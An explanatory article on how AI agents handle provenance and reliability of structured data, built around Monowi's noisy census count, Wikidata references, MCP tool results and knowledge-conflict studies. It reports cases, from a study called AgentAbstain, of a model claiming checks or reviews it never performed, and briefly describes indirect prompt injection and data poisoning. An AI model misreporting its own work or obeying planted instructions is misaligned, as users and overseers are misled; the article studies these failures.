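# Do AI agents verify the structured data they query?

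## What would it mean for an agent to verify the data it queries?

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps and calls tools such as search engines, databases or programs that run code. A language model on its own writes from what it absorbed in training, which excludes later events and covers earlier ones incompletely. Tool calls can supply the missing information. The model writes a short request in a fixed format, ordinary software outside the model carries it out, and the result is added to the text from which the model continues. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) similarly fetches outside material and places it in the model's input before the model answers a question. According to *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), developers add retrieval to ground answers in external evidence, because models that rely on their training alone often make up false statements.

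Much of what agents fetch is structured data, meaning data in fixed fields, such as the rows of a database table or records that pair a label with a value. Knowledge graphs are also structured data, and they store facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Monowi, located in, Nebraska). A table cell for a town's population usually holds just the number, without the clues a newspaper paragraph often includes about where the number came from and how sure the writer is of it.

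An agent did not produce the data it queries and can rarely see how anyone else did. "Verifying" that data could mean several things, and one example, the population of a village in Nebraska, is enough to show how they differ.

### From a stored record to an answer

Suppose a user asks an agent how many people live in Monowi, Nebraska. City Population's *Monowi*, which republishes US Census Bureau figures, lists the village's population in a single row: 6 in the 1990 census, 2 in 2000, 1 in 2010, 2 in 2020, and an estimated 2 in July 2024. If a database holds the same table, the model might turn the question into the query `SELECT population FROM census WHERE place = 'Monowi' AND state = 'Nebraska' AND year = 2020`. The user didn't specify details such as which table or year to use, or whether to prefer a census count or an estimate, so the model chooses them. The database then returns 2.

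Software then converts the row into text, a step known as serialisation. The text might be a labelled record like `{"place": "Monowi", "population": 2}` or a small table. Schuster and colleagues, for instance, gave models their test records as tables in Markdown, a plain-text notation. The software adds this text to the model's input with a label that identifies it. In one of OpenAI's message formats, a tool's output has the role "tool" and carries that tool's name. The user's question and the digit 2 are now a few lines apart in the same text, and the model continues that text by answering that Monowi has a population of two.

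Any of these stages can fail while the output still looks normal. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, argues that the dangerous failures of agents working with databases are often silent: the query runs and the numbers look plausible, but the resulting claim is unsupported. In the Monowi case, though, no stage failed. The query was sensible, the database returned the right row, serialisation preserved the digit and the answer repeated it.

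Elsie Eiler is the only resident of Monowi, Nebraska, and its mayor, clerk, treasurer, librarian and bartender. According to The Independent's *Mystery second person living in one-person Nebraska town revealed in census*, she has been the only resident since her husband died in 2004. Sofia Paftounou (2026), in *Μόνοουι*, reported for a Greek news site that this was still true in August 2026, when Eiler was 92. The 2020 census counted two residents. A census spokeswoman said the second was "noise", a small deliberate distortion that the Census Bureau adds so that nobody can identify the people behind a figure. Together, City Population's breakdowns for 2020 describe two white women, one aged 80 or over and the other between 60 and 64.

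### Five checks on one number

Someone who set out to verify the 2020 figure could run at least five checks on it.

| Check | Question | The 2020 figure for Monowi |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Who published the value? | The US Census Bureau |
| Integrity | Has anyone altered it since? | No, the Bureau published 2 |
| Currency | Has a later value replaced it? | The 2024 estimate is also 2 |
| Completeness | Did the query return everything that matched? | Yes, one village and one row |
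| Truth | Does the value match the world? | No |

The issuer check depends on provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what people or programs did to it. Groth and Moreau (2013) write in *PROV-Overview*, an introduction to the provenance standard of the web standards body W3C, that people can use this record to assess the data's quality, reliability or trustworthiness. Making that assessment is a separate step from recording the provenance. Source credibility is how likely a source is, or is thought to be, to tell the truth. Researchers have studied it since at least the 1950s, at first by asking people which version of a story they believed when print, radio and television disagreed. Following that tradition, Schuster and colleagues distinguish presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions about a kind of source, from reputed credibility, which rests on what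 third parties report. The Census Bureau scores well on both but is still wrong about Monowi.

Checking the integrity of data requires a reference to compare it against. The Bureau changed the count before publishing it, so a comparison with the Bureau's own file would show a perfect match. That comparison would rule out tampering between the issuer and the agent, but it would not detect changes the issuer had already made.

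It is hard to judge whether a value is current because it has two dates, the time it describes and the time someone recorded it. In Zhang's running example, a user asks how many accounts were reachable from a given account during March, as recorded on March 1. On March 10 someone corrects an error in the loaded data, and later the saved answer goes into a fraud report. The answer matched the database when the agent gave it but may no longer match. In the Monowi example, the 2010 figure of 1 is out of date but happens to be right, so an agent that sensibly prefers the newest record ends up with the wrong number.

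Completeness matters a great deal for counts and lists, but hardly at all for a question about a single village. The database in Zhang's example returns 100 rows per page by default and reports a total of 343. An agent that counts only the rows on the first page will wrongly answer 100, even though every row is genuine.

The remaining check is whether the data is true. Nothing in the row or the rest of the table would have exposed the phantom resident, but the Census Bureau's documentation gives grounds for suspicion. Its *Invariants Set for 2020 Census Data Products* (2020) lists the statistics released without noise, which include total population only for states and larger areas. Totals for towns are therefore inexact by design. The Bureau's *Protecting the Confidentiality of the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* explains that the amount of noise does not depend directly on a place's size,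 so five extra people are as likely to turn up in an area of 10,000 as in an area of 100. That is an error of 0.05% in the larger place and 5% in the smaller one. In Monowi, one extra person doubles the population. The Washington Examiner quoted David Drozd, a researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, who called the motive for adding noise honourable but warned of "places that don't match reality". An agent that receives only the row lacks this context, which the interfaces between databases and models often drop.

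Agents can also treat a passed check as settling a question it didn't cover. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, describes a run in which the model Gemini 3 Flash called a tool for verifying wellness evidence. The tool does not assess whether someone could plausibly have been in the places claimed, but after a check passed, the model concluded that the timestamps "have been verified and are in full alignment".

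### Support and truth

An answer has support when it follows from the data that the agent retrieved. Zhang makes this precise with an idea from database theory, the certain answer. Let R be the rows that the database delivered, and let δ be the facts that it reported about the full result, such as an exact total. Many possible full results S might be consistent with both:

Rep = { S : R ⊆ S, and S satisfies every fact in δ }

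Zhang also ties this set to a particular version of the database. A claim about the result is certified if it holds for every S in the set. With 100 rows delivered and an exact total of 343, the claim "343 accounts" is certified and "100 accounts" is refuted. "No account in Ohio was reachable" is neither, because any of the 243 missing rows might be in Ohio. If 12 of the delivered rows meet another condition, the count for the full result must be between 12 and 255.

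For Monowi, the database returned the one matching row in full, so this reasoning certifies the statement "The census table gives 2 for Monowi in 2020." Zhang is explicit that it never certifies claims about the world, such as "Two people live in Monowi." To get from the first statement to the second, an agent needs the extra premise that the table is accurate for places of this size, and no query over the table supplies it. This step is easy to miss because the two statements sound almost identical in ordinary speech.

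A tool's output can also influence a decision without justifying it, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how researchers record what agents do. *AgentAbstain* includes a case of this too. After the researchers removed the tool for reading a student's financial-aid application, Gemini 3 Flash used another tool that returns only data on the consistency of exemptions. It then reported that it had reviewed the application details and seen no sign of a disbursement schedule. The model had never seen the application, although it could have been right about the schedule by luck.

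An agent that ignored the census row and answered "one" from a half-remembered news story would also be right without support from the data it had fetched. An evaluation that grades answers against the retrieved record would mark "one" wrong and "two" correct.

### When an agent should defer to its tools

The half-remembered news story and the census row form a knowledge conflict, a contradiction between a retrieved item and what the model learned in training. Two retrieved items can also conflict. Google's *Monowi* entry, from the company's knowledge graph, at one point listed a population of 1 for 2022, so an agent that queried both sources would get 2 for 2020 and 1 for 2022. It could make the plausible mistake of assuming that somebody had moved away, or wrongly choose the census figure because the source is more authoritative. Schuster and colleagues trace such conflicts to ambiguous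 names, outdated documents, and false or misleading information. The census figure doesn't fit neatly into these categories because its publisher blurred it on purpose.

Agents should not generally trust their own memory over the data they query. As *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) notes, agents use tools to reach information and perform computations beyond what the model has stored. A model that overruled a database whenever the two disagreed would discard the corrections and updates that the database is meant to provide. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how its Claude models should behave, similarly says that Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of low-quality websites. This seems a sound default, but it works less well for false values in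 reputable tables, which seldom come with any evidence of a fault.

Deference can go too far. When experimenters made web search return false results, agents adopted them 68.0% of the time on average, according to *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) describes the skill an agent needs as deciding when to trust, discount or ignore a tool's information. It proposes comparing an agent that receives misleading results with a matched agent that receives no evidence on the task. The tool is a liability if the misled agent does worse, which the experiments found can happen.

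Checking a result by running the query again is often impossible or expensive. Zhang lists the reasons: the data may sit behind a service that nobody can replay, the state that the agent read may no longer exist, some operations give different results each time, and repeating an expensive query doubles the bill. For Monowi, rerunning the query would also be useless because the table would return 2 again. To catch the error, the agent would need information that is independent of the table.

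A rough rule for when such a check is worth making is

p · d · L > c + (1 − p) · f · M

Here p is the probability that the value is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the harm an uncaught error would do, and c is the effort the check takes, measured on the same scale as harm. The last term covers false alarms: f is the chance that the check leads the agent to reject a correct value, and M is the harm of doing so. If we ignore false alarms, and one value in a hundred is wrong and the check catches half of the errors, checking is worthwhile only when L is more than 200 times c. It probably isn't worthwhile for a trivia question about Nebraska, but it may well be for a formula that allots money per resident to very small villages, because both p and L are higher there.

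An agent also can't solve the problem by doubting everything. Zhang observes that a system could label every answer "uncertified" and never release an unsupported claim, but it would certify nothing for its users. He therefore proposes reporting how often a system answers, how often it can certify what it asserts, and how often it makes unsupported claims. The aim is for an agent to trust selectively, which it can do only if something in its input distinguishes doubtful values from sound ones.

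### False data and hidden instructions

Someone with write access to a database can harm an agent by entering a wrong value or by entering text that works as a command, such as a note in a customer record with an instruction to email the whole table to an outside address. Security researchers call the second method indirect prompt injection, and developers have rules that specifically address it. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside such material as information rather than commands it must obey. In OpenAI's format, tool messages rank below all others when instructions conflict.

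Neither rule helps with the number 2, because it contains no instruction. A ranking of whose instructions to follow is also a poor guide to which source is right about a village. The tool message ranks last as a source of instructions, but it may still be the best available evidence on a matter of fact.

Poisoning, the deliberate planting of false entries in a data store, falls between the two problems. Zhang groups poisoned memory with injection, under subversion, and puts dirty data and faulty tools in a separate category, which separates attacks from accidents. An agent trying to verify a value will find it hard to tell which it is facing, because a poisoned population figure and a mistyped one can both be plausible numbers in the right field. Even an agent that follows no instructions found in the data will still repeat both. But an attacker can choose the entry where a false value does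 the most damage, while typing errors and privacy noise occur regardless of how the number will be used.

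## Why does data reach the model without its provenance?

In the Monowi example, the Census Bureau's warning about noise never reached the model. Software can drop this kind of context when it selects what to fetch, converts the selection to text, or passes that text through a tool interface, all before the model makes any judgment about the data.

### Relevance decides what gets retrieved

In a standard RAG system, a retriever compares the user's question with every document in a database and passes the few most similar ones to the language model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) criticise this design for relying solely on relevance and ignoring differences in source reliability.

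The usual similarity score makes the problem easy to see. A neural network E turns the question q and each document t into lists of numbers, called embeddings, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

s(q, t) = E(q) · E(t) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(t)‖)

The score depends only on the words of the question and the words of the document. If the same sentence about Monowi appears on the Census Bureau's website and on a spam blog, E produces the same list for both copies, so they get the same score. Older scores are based on how often the question's words occur in each document, with more weight for rare words and an adjustment for document length. They have no term for reliability either.

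A false document can easily outrank a true one. For the question "What is the population of Monowi, Nebraska?", a score that counts shared words ranks "The population of Monowi, Nebraska is 14" above "Elsie Eiler has lived alone in the village since 2004". The first sentence is false but repeats most of the question, while the second is good evidence but shares none of the question's distinctive words. Attackers can therefore write false documents that closely match the questions they expect. Hwang and colleagues also cite a report that Perplexity, a commercial search assistant, spread misinformation from AI-generated spam blogs.

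A publisher's name can affect the score if it appears in the document, but only as more words to match. If a question mentions the census, documents that mention the census will score higher, whoever wrote them. Web search engines have long used other signals as well, such as how many pages link to a site, but a company's internal records usually have no such links. Hwang and colleagues propose weighting documents by the reliability of their source, which requires a system to at least keep track of which source each document came from.

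The agent also learns little about what retrieval left out. Zhang notes that these systems rarely report their recall, the share of relevant items they found. An agent that receives five documents can't tell whether they were the only five on the subject or the top five of thousands.

Unlike a similarity search, a database query returns the rows that meet a condition and doesn't need to rank them. But the condition `place = 'Monowi'` doesn't account for reliability any more than cosine similarity does. A row's origin can affect the result only if the table has a column for it and the query uses that column.

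### Two ways to query Wikidata

Wikidata, a knowledge graph that volunteers and automated programs edit together, records the origins of its data. According to *RQSS*, a study of its references by Hosseini Beghaeiraveri, Gray and McNeill, Wikidata had nearly 100 million items and more than 1.7 billion statements in August 2022. The study describes it as the only open general-purpose knowledge graph that supports references for individual statements. For instance, the statement of Albert Einstein's sex or gender has two sets of references, one with three details and the other with two.

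A Wikidata statement can have four parts: a value, qualifiers such as a date, a rank, and references. The most common way to query it returns only the first. In SPARQL, Wikidata's query language, a request for Monowi's population can be as short as this (P1082 is Wikidata's code for population):

```
SELECT ?population WHERE {
  ?village rdfs:label "Monowi"@en ;
           wdt:P1082 ?population .
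}
```

The prefix `wdt:` leads directly from the village to the number. To get the rest, a query has to go through the statement itself:

```
SELECT ?population ?date ?rank ?source ?url WHERE {
  ?village rdfs:label "Monowi"@en ;
           p:P1082 ?statement .
  ?statement ps:P1082 ?population ;
             wikibase:rank ?rank .
  OPTIONAL { ?statement pq:P585 ?date . }
  OPTIONAL {
    ?statement prov:wasDerivedFrom ?reference .
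    OPTIONAL { ?reference pr:P248 ?source . }
    OPTIONAL { ?reference pr:P854 ?url . }
  }
}
```

Here `p:` leads to the statement, `ps:` to its value, `pq:` to a qualifier and `pr:` to a detail of a reference. The `prov:wasDerivedFrom` link comes from the W3C provenance standard that Groth and Moreau introduced. Both queries read the same record, but an agent that runs the short one gets only the number, even if an editor cited the census.

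Editors can rank a statement as preferred, normal or deprecated. The short query uses the direct link, which exists only for the best-ranked values, so it leaves out known errors. But the output doesn't include the rank, and the model has no sign that Wikidata held other values. Editors also often give the newest figure the preferred rank, which for Monowi would hide the correct count from 2010.

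Dropping the qualifiers can change what a statement means. According to *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records*, Wikidata's editors use qualifiers such as "nature of statement" and "sourcing circumstances" to express uncertainty and competing hypotheses. Without them, a presumed date looks the same as one taken from a birth certificate.

Some copies of Wikidata contain only the best-ranked direct values, which Wikidata calls "truthy", and omit references and qualifiers. OpenLink Software's *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (2025) introduced a public database of this kind with about 8.1 billion triples. An agent connected to such a copy can't retrieve the references, even with a longer query.

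#### How good are the references?

Even on the full database, the longer query helps only if somebody added a reference. Hosseini Beghaeiraveri and colleagues report that more than 73% of statements had at least one. They took that figure from a statistics page in August 2022 and warned that the page had recently stopped producing sensible information. In their own random samples, from a January 2022 copy, the figure was 76% to 77%. Coverage varied widely by subject, and only 27% of statements in their sample about ships had a reference. Analysts at Wikimedia Deutschland were still building a monthly measure of whether statements that need references have them in mid-2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reference Completeness of Wikidata's Data*.

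Hosseini Beghaeiraveri and colleagues defined 40 measures of reference quality and automated the 34 that need no human judgment. The average score was 0.58 out of 1. References scored well on accuracy, availability and security, and worse on completeness and verifiability. Accuracy here means that a reference is well formed, so a reference can score well on it even if the cited page never mentions the fact.

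An earlier study by Piscopo and colleagues in 2017 tested more directly whether references support their statements. Crowdworkers judged references for fewer than 300 statements, and a machine-learning model then extended their judgments to all of Wikidata's external sources in English. About 70% were relevant, meaning they applied directly to the statement and supported it, and about 80% were authoritative. By that estimate, an agent that took the presence of a reference as a sign of support would have been wrong about three times in ten.

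A value can also be false even when its reference meets every standard. According to *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021), Wikidata's guidelines say that references should be relevant, authoritative and easy to access. The Census Bureau's page on Monowi meets all three criteria. The longer query would still be useful, because it would lead an agent to the Bureau and its documentation.

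### Tool interfaces rarely ask for a source

Many agents reach databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for connecting models to outside software. A program called a server offers tools, and a client program calls them for the model. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), in the protocol's 28 July 2026 version, sets out what a tool may return. A result can contain text, images, audio, structured values, and files or links to them. Content items, such as text, can carry optional notes on their intended audience, their priority and when they were last modified. The modification time could help an agent judge whether a value is current, but there is no standard field for the source. A server may link to the file its data came from, but it doesn't have to.

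The specification's own examples show how little a valid result needs. In one, a tool returns the weather in New York as 72°F and "Partly cloudy", without naming a weather station or a time of measurement. In another, a weather tool declares a schema, a list of the fields its results must have, that requires temperature, conditions and humidity. The protocol recommends that clients check results against the schema, but this establishes only that the temperature is a number. The developer can choose to add the station and the time to the schema, and the server would then have to supply them.

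Developers can also attach their own information in a free-form field named `_meta`. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) recommends that servers put their name and version there, but warns that the name is self-reported, that the protocol doesn't verify it, and that nobody should rely on it for security decisions. Even an accurate name identifies only the program that delivered the value. A server called "census-lookup" could be passing on a table that somebody copied from a blog. The `_meta` field can also hold a trace identifier, which lets engineers follow a request through their software but doesn't record the data's history.

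The protocol's designers have thought hard about trust, but mostly in connection with what tools do. A server can describe a tool with hints, for example that it only reads data or that it reaches outside its own environment. Clients must treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a server could label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". In a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers acknowledged that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. A user's single decision to install a server therefore covers every value it later returns.

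The same objection applies to a mandatory source field, because a dishonest server could fill it with anything. I think the objection is weaker here, but only because dishonesty is not the usual problem. Honest servers also pass on mistyped, outdated and deliberately blurred values, and an accurate label would help an agent with those.

Five proposals for new annotations were open at the time of the March post, including one on trust and sensitivity from staff at GitHub and OpenAI. A working group was also due to discuss whether annotations belong on tool results as well as tool descriptions. Until the protocol has such a field, developers can define their own inside `_meta`, but off-the-shelf clients won't read a key they weren't built to handle.

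Servers often discard information they already have. *Structured Content vs Content*, a 2026 survey of the code of 22 popular MCP servers, found that 19 sent their results only as text. One of these, Supabase's database server, defines a schema for every database tool but drops it before sending. The server for the search service Tavily receives a relevance score with each search result, but reduces the result to text containing only the title, address and content. Since the address is kept, plain text can still identify the source. The survey covers only format, so it doesn't count how many servers name the origin of their data.

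Better citations in the agent's final answer wouldn't supply the missing provenance. Attribution research links claims to the sources that support them but, as Wang and colleagues observe, usually treats each source as given. An agent can correctly cite "census-lookup" for the number 2 without telling the reader where the server got it.

### Zhang's three design defects

Zhang groups failures like these by what a designer would have to change. His position paper sets out a research agenda. Its evidence comes from a selection of other people's studies, and he doesn't claim to have covered the field.

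One defect, which Zhang calls misallocation, is giving a component a duty it can't reliably perform. Developers routinely expect models to count, do arithmetic, copy identifiers and keep track of whether a result is complete. Zhang's main evidence is a study by Li and colleagues in which models chose among supplied options. In most of the wrong choices, the model had read the facts correctly. Where the facts fully determined the right action, the models were about 20 points less accurate at choosing the action than at reading the facts. When ordinary code worked out the action from the models' own factual answers, accuracy rose to between 96% and 100%. Giving those answers back to the model helped less and turned some right choices into wrong ones.

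Zhang cautions that Li and colleagues didn't study agents that work with databases, and he takes their results as evidence that misallocation exists, not as a measure of how common it is. Provenance is also a harder case, because a model judging the reliability of a 2 that arrives without its provenance lacks the relevant facts, whereas the models in their study had the facts and combined them badly.

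The deciding fact is missing either because nobody recorded it or because the interface didn't expose it, and that absence is itself a defect. Wikidata's unreferenced statements and the short query are both examples. Zhang argues that a stronger model might misread an interface less often but can't supply what the interface omits. He cites a study in which a short document defining a company's measures raised the accuracy of model-written database queries by 17 to 23 points. That is a large gain from context alone, but it comes from a single dataset and concerns the meaning of the data, not its source.

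Databases often lose information about where their data came from long before an agent queries them. When someone merges two customer records or corrects a value, the new version usually overwrites the old. Language models now do some of this cleaning, and Zhang notes that studies of this work report how accurate it was, but not which repairs the models made or on what evidence. Models also extract many of the stored facts from text. Agents' own memories have a similar weakness, because they seldom distinguish when something was true from when the agent learned it.

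In the remaining defect, the system records and exposes the fact, but nothing acts on it. For example, a database might report that a result is incomplete while the agent treats it as complete and no other software stops it. Zhang's clearest evidence that enforcement helps comes from skills, the stored procedures that some agents reuse. One system tested new skills before adding them to its library, and when researchers removed that test, the share of tasks the system passed fell from 71.1% to 41.1%. A bad procedure differs from a bad population figure, but the result shows that a check can matter a great deal when the system must apply it. Zhang's proposed safeguards build on this idea.

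His evidence supports the distinctions better than it supports any estimate of how often each defect occurs. The distinctions are still useful for choosing a remedy, since a `source` column doesn't help if nobody knows the source or if every query leaves the column out.

### What remains for the model to explain

Some failures can be explained without faulting the model's judgment. Suppose two databases return the same text, `{"place": "Monowi", "population": 2}`, and the value is sound in one and false in the other. If the rest of the input is also the same, the model can't tell the two cases apart, however careful it is. The model may have learned in training which values are plausible, but that knowledge applies equally to both cases.

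Without a source column, an agent can miss the rows most worth checking. Suppose half of a table's rows come from a supplier whose values are wrong 1% of the time, and half from one whose values are wrong 20% of the time. To an agent that can't see the source, every value has a 10.5% chance of being wrong. If a check catches half of all errors and an uncaught error is 15 times as bad as having to run a check, then, ignoring false alarms, checking is worthwhile only when a value's chance of being wrong is above about 13.3%. A sensible agent would therefore check nothing. With the column, it would check only the second supplier's rows.

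Model behaviour becomes the issue when the input or the model's own knowledge contains a reason for doubt. Zhang cites the benchmark ClashEval, in which models adopted incorrect retrieved content more than 60% of the time even though they had the correct answer from training. He lists this as a failure of enforcement because no rule determined whether the retrieved content or the model's own answer should take precedence. It is at least as much a finding about models, because they usually adopted the content despite having evidence against it. A missing source field may have made the choice harder, but it can't fully explain the result.

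For the same reason, an adoption rate such as the 68.0% in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* is hard to interpret alone. Most careful people would believe a false result about an unfamiliar subject if nothing suggested it was wrong. Believing one is less reasonable when the model answers the question correctly without the tool, and researchers can measure this separately as the override rate.

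It is also harder to separate the system's role from the model's when an agent writes its own queries. If a developer built a tool around Wikidata's short query, the developer left out the references. If the agent could have written either query and chose the short one, the references were available and the model didn't request them. An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by putting the provenance directly into the model's input and checking whether its answers change. If they do, the interface was limiting the model by omitting provenance. If they don't, adding a source field to every tool would achieve little by itself.

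## Do models believe structured data more than prose?

Researchers have tested this by giving models contradictory evidence in different formats and recording which side the answer repeats. Here, "believing" a source means only repeating its claim. The results show no general preference for either structured data or prose. Although people associate tables with official records, these results give no general reason to expect a model to repeat a false population figure for Monowi more often from a table row than from a sentence in a news story.

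### Twelve thousand contradictions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) test this most directly in *Format as a Prior*. They drew 4,000 entries from ConflictBank, a public collection of conflicting claims. Each entry has one factual claim and three counterclaims, all with supporting prose, so the sample gave 12,000 contradictory pairs. In one pair, one passage describes the politician Marie-France de Rose as a Barcelona provincial deputy, and the other as a member of the European Parliament.

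The team used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rewrite passages as tables, knowledge-graph triples or infoboxes (the panels of labelled facts beside Wikipedia articles). They left other passages as prose and tested all six pairings of the four formats. The passage on the European Parliament became ten triples, beginning with (Marie-France de Rose, holds_position, member of the European Parliament). The team checked 600 conversions by hand and found that 98.7% preserved the facts.

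To keep memory out of the results, the team first asked each model every question 16 times without evidence. If the model ever gave the factual claim, they dropped that question for that model. They also randomised which side came first. The ten models were GPT-4o-mini and nine downloadable models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

An answer could side with source A, side with source B, or report both. If A, B and Both stand for the number of answers of each kind, the two measures are:

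Dual coverage rate = Both / (A + B + Both)

Format preference ratio = A / (A + B)

When tables were set against prose, Qwen3-8B followed the table in 475 answers, followed the prose in 1,197 and reported both in 189. Its dual coverage rate was 10.2%, and its format preference ratio was 0.28, where 0.5 is neutral.

When the formats differed, the models' average dual coverage rates ranged from 3.01% to 24.02%. The prompt's instruction to answer "concisely" partly explains these low rates, because it discourages models from setting out both sides. But the same instruction applied when both sides were prose, and those rates ranged from 11% to 44%. Mixing formats seems to matter most when they look very different. Averaged over the ten models, the published counts give a rate of 8% for infoboxes against prose but 24% for infoboxes against tables, close to the 30% for prose against prose.

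### Prose beat tables, but the ranking is shaky

The prose had one advantage that had little to do with format, which was that it kept signs of support that the conversion to triples removed. The passage about the European Parliament, for example, cites the Parliament's website, the French foreign ministry and the European Commission, and none of the ten triples mentions them. A model that followed such a passage had a fair reason to do so.

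In a separate test, Liu and colleagues matched the facts in the structured data and the prose, and the models still preferred prose. On average, they chose tables over prose 39.8% of the time, knowledge graphs 33.6% and infoboxes 23.5%. All ten models preferred prose to tables, although Gemma 2 27B did so narrowly, by 844 answers to 782.

The order of the structured formats is less secure. This table compares the matched test with two others from the same paper, using averages worked out from its published counts:

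| Format, against prose | Converter chose the number of facts | Matched facts | Exactly four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Knowledge graphs | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Infoboxes | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Knowledge graphs matched prose only when the converter could choose how much to include, probably because the instructions for triples asked for every distinct fact and so produced more entries. The ratio was 0.33 with four triples and 0.47 with twelve. When both sides were tables, a table with twelve facts beat one with four in 67% of the answers that favored either one. Extra detail can reflect a careful source, but someone planting a false record can add it just as easily.

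The number of facts doesn't explain why tables did so much better in the matched test than in the four-fact test, and the paper offers no other explanation. Its conclusion that tables are the most competitive structured format rests on one of the three tests. A later paper, Eliav's *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), cites the ranking as tables, knowledge graphs, infoboxes and then unstructured text. But text should come first, because every ratio in the matched test is below 0.5.

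Liu and colleagues also damaged the brackets, colons and separators in structured data while leaving the facts intact. They conclude that models treat well-formed structure as a sign of reliability. The counts support this for tables, but the effect is small. All ten models favored clean tables over heavily damaged ones, choosing the clean table in an average of 53% of the answers that took a side. Against prose, heavy damage lowered the tables' ratio from 0.40 to 0.36. For knowledge graphs, eight of the ten models favored the damaged version. Good syntax is not evidence of accuracy anyway, because a database formats false rows the same way as true ones.

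### Rebalancing attention

The team then looked inside three of the smaller models for a cause. As a model produces each word, a mechanism called attention weights some parts of the input more than others. The more unevenly a model divided its attention between the two sources, the less often it reported both, with correlations from −0.31 to −0.54. However, when the models chose one source, they chose the one that had received *less* attention 82% of the time, so attention is evidently not a measure of trust.

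To test for causation, the researchers forced the two sources to receive equal total attention. They multiplied every attention weight on the first source by m̄/m₁ and every weight on the second by m̄/m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the sources' original totals and m̄ is their average. In Qwen3-8B, with tables against prose, this raised dual coverage from 8.5% to 16.8% but barely changed the preference ratio, which went from 0.30 to 0.27. Across the three models, only the gain in coverage was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues suspect that the preference comes from the mix of formats in training data, but they didn't test this.

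### Triples, charts and time series

Experiments from 2026 often found that models believed structured data more than prose. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models both text passages and knowledge-graph triples, then made one of the two false. When both were correct, GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right answer to 87% of 802 simple questions. That fell to 52% with false text and 32% with false triples. False triples reduced accuracy more than false text in all nine general-purpose models they tested, although asking for step-by-step reasoning could shift models towards the text.

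Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because both studies tested Qwen3-8B. With matched facts in the earlier study, it preferred prose to triples by 1,011 answers to 630. In the later one, false triples cut its score from 76% to 8%, while false text cut it only to 52%. The studies also used different materials, which could matter. Zhao and colleagues supplied about two triples per question, which stated the answer outright. Their true text was the opening of the answer's own Wikipedia article, and a model added the relevant fact if it was missing. For a question about someone's birthplace, the model being tested would have had to find the person in a passage about a city. The passages in *Format as a Prior* were about the disputed claim itself.

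*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conflicting numbers and prose. Each model received a series of 16 risk readings and a written summary that pointed the other way, then predicted whether the next reading would be above 0.5. The correct source alternated between the numbers and the summary. Qwen3 models favoured the numbers, Llama and Mistral leaned towards the summary, and Gemma was the most balanced. The source that came later in the prompt generally had more influence. When the two sources covered different periods, the models mostly followed the newer one, so a clear reason to prefer one source could outweigh format. A wrong forecast attributed to an external tool misled several models far more than either format did.

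Two more recent commercial models followed charts over prose especially often. *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) paired 229 charts with written reports that supported a different answer. Among answers that matched either the chart or the report, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the report only 3.5% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14.4%, even with the chart slightly blurred. Both followed the report much more often once the chart became hard to read. The charts showed real data and the reports gave invented figures, so anything the models had learned about the subject in training would also have favoured the charts.

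The same GPT model had the opposite preference on arithmetic. Ghosh and colleagues showed it one problem as ordinary text and a different problem as a picture of text, and it answered the one in ordinary text in 60% to 66% of classifiable cases, so its preference evidently depended on the task. Other studies of images also found no fixed rule. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026), preferences shifted as the researchers degraded the text or the image, by amounts that varied between models and datasets. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that models were slightly more likely to accept evidence over their own knowledge when the evidence came as an image, but when text and image conflicted, changing their order could reverse the preference.

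### Reading a format and believing it

A model that can't find the answer in a table will follow the prose, and the result will look like distrust of tables. Suppose a model has no preference at all. It always finds the answer in prose, misses it in structured data with probability t, and picks a side at random when it finds both. Its format preference ratio will be

(1 − t) / 2

The tables' ratio of 0.398 would then require the model to miss the answer in about 20% of tables, which is plausible for a small model. The infoboxes' ratio of 0.235 would require it to miss 53% of answers, which is much harder to believe because infoboxes are short lists of labelled facts. Trouble reading the data might explain much of the table result, but probably not all of the infobox result.

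Liu and colleagues didn't report how well each model answers from a single source, which would have shown whether misreading explains the models' preferences. Carletti and colleagues did report this, and every model scored very highly when given only the correct source. Qwen3's preference for numbers is therefore hard to attribute to misreading. Llama and Mistral were slightly less accurate with numbers alone, which may partly explain their preference for text.

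Studies differ on whether models read tables or text more accurately. Eliav cites a 2024 study by Oh and colleagues in which accuracy was about 40% higher, in relative terms, with tables than with natural text. In *BRIDGE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, ChatGPT scored 4.63 when the evidence was in text and 4.10 when it was in tables. Gemini scored 4.25 and 3.37, and Qwen scored almost the same on both. The text and table questions were different, so the table questions may have been harder.

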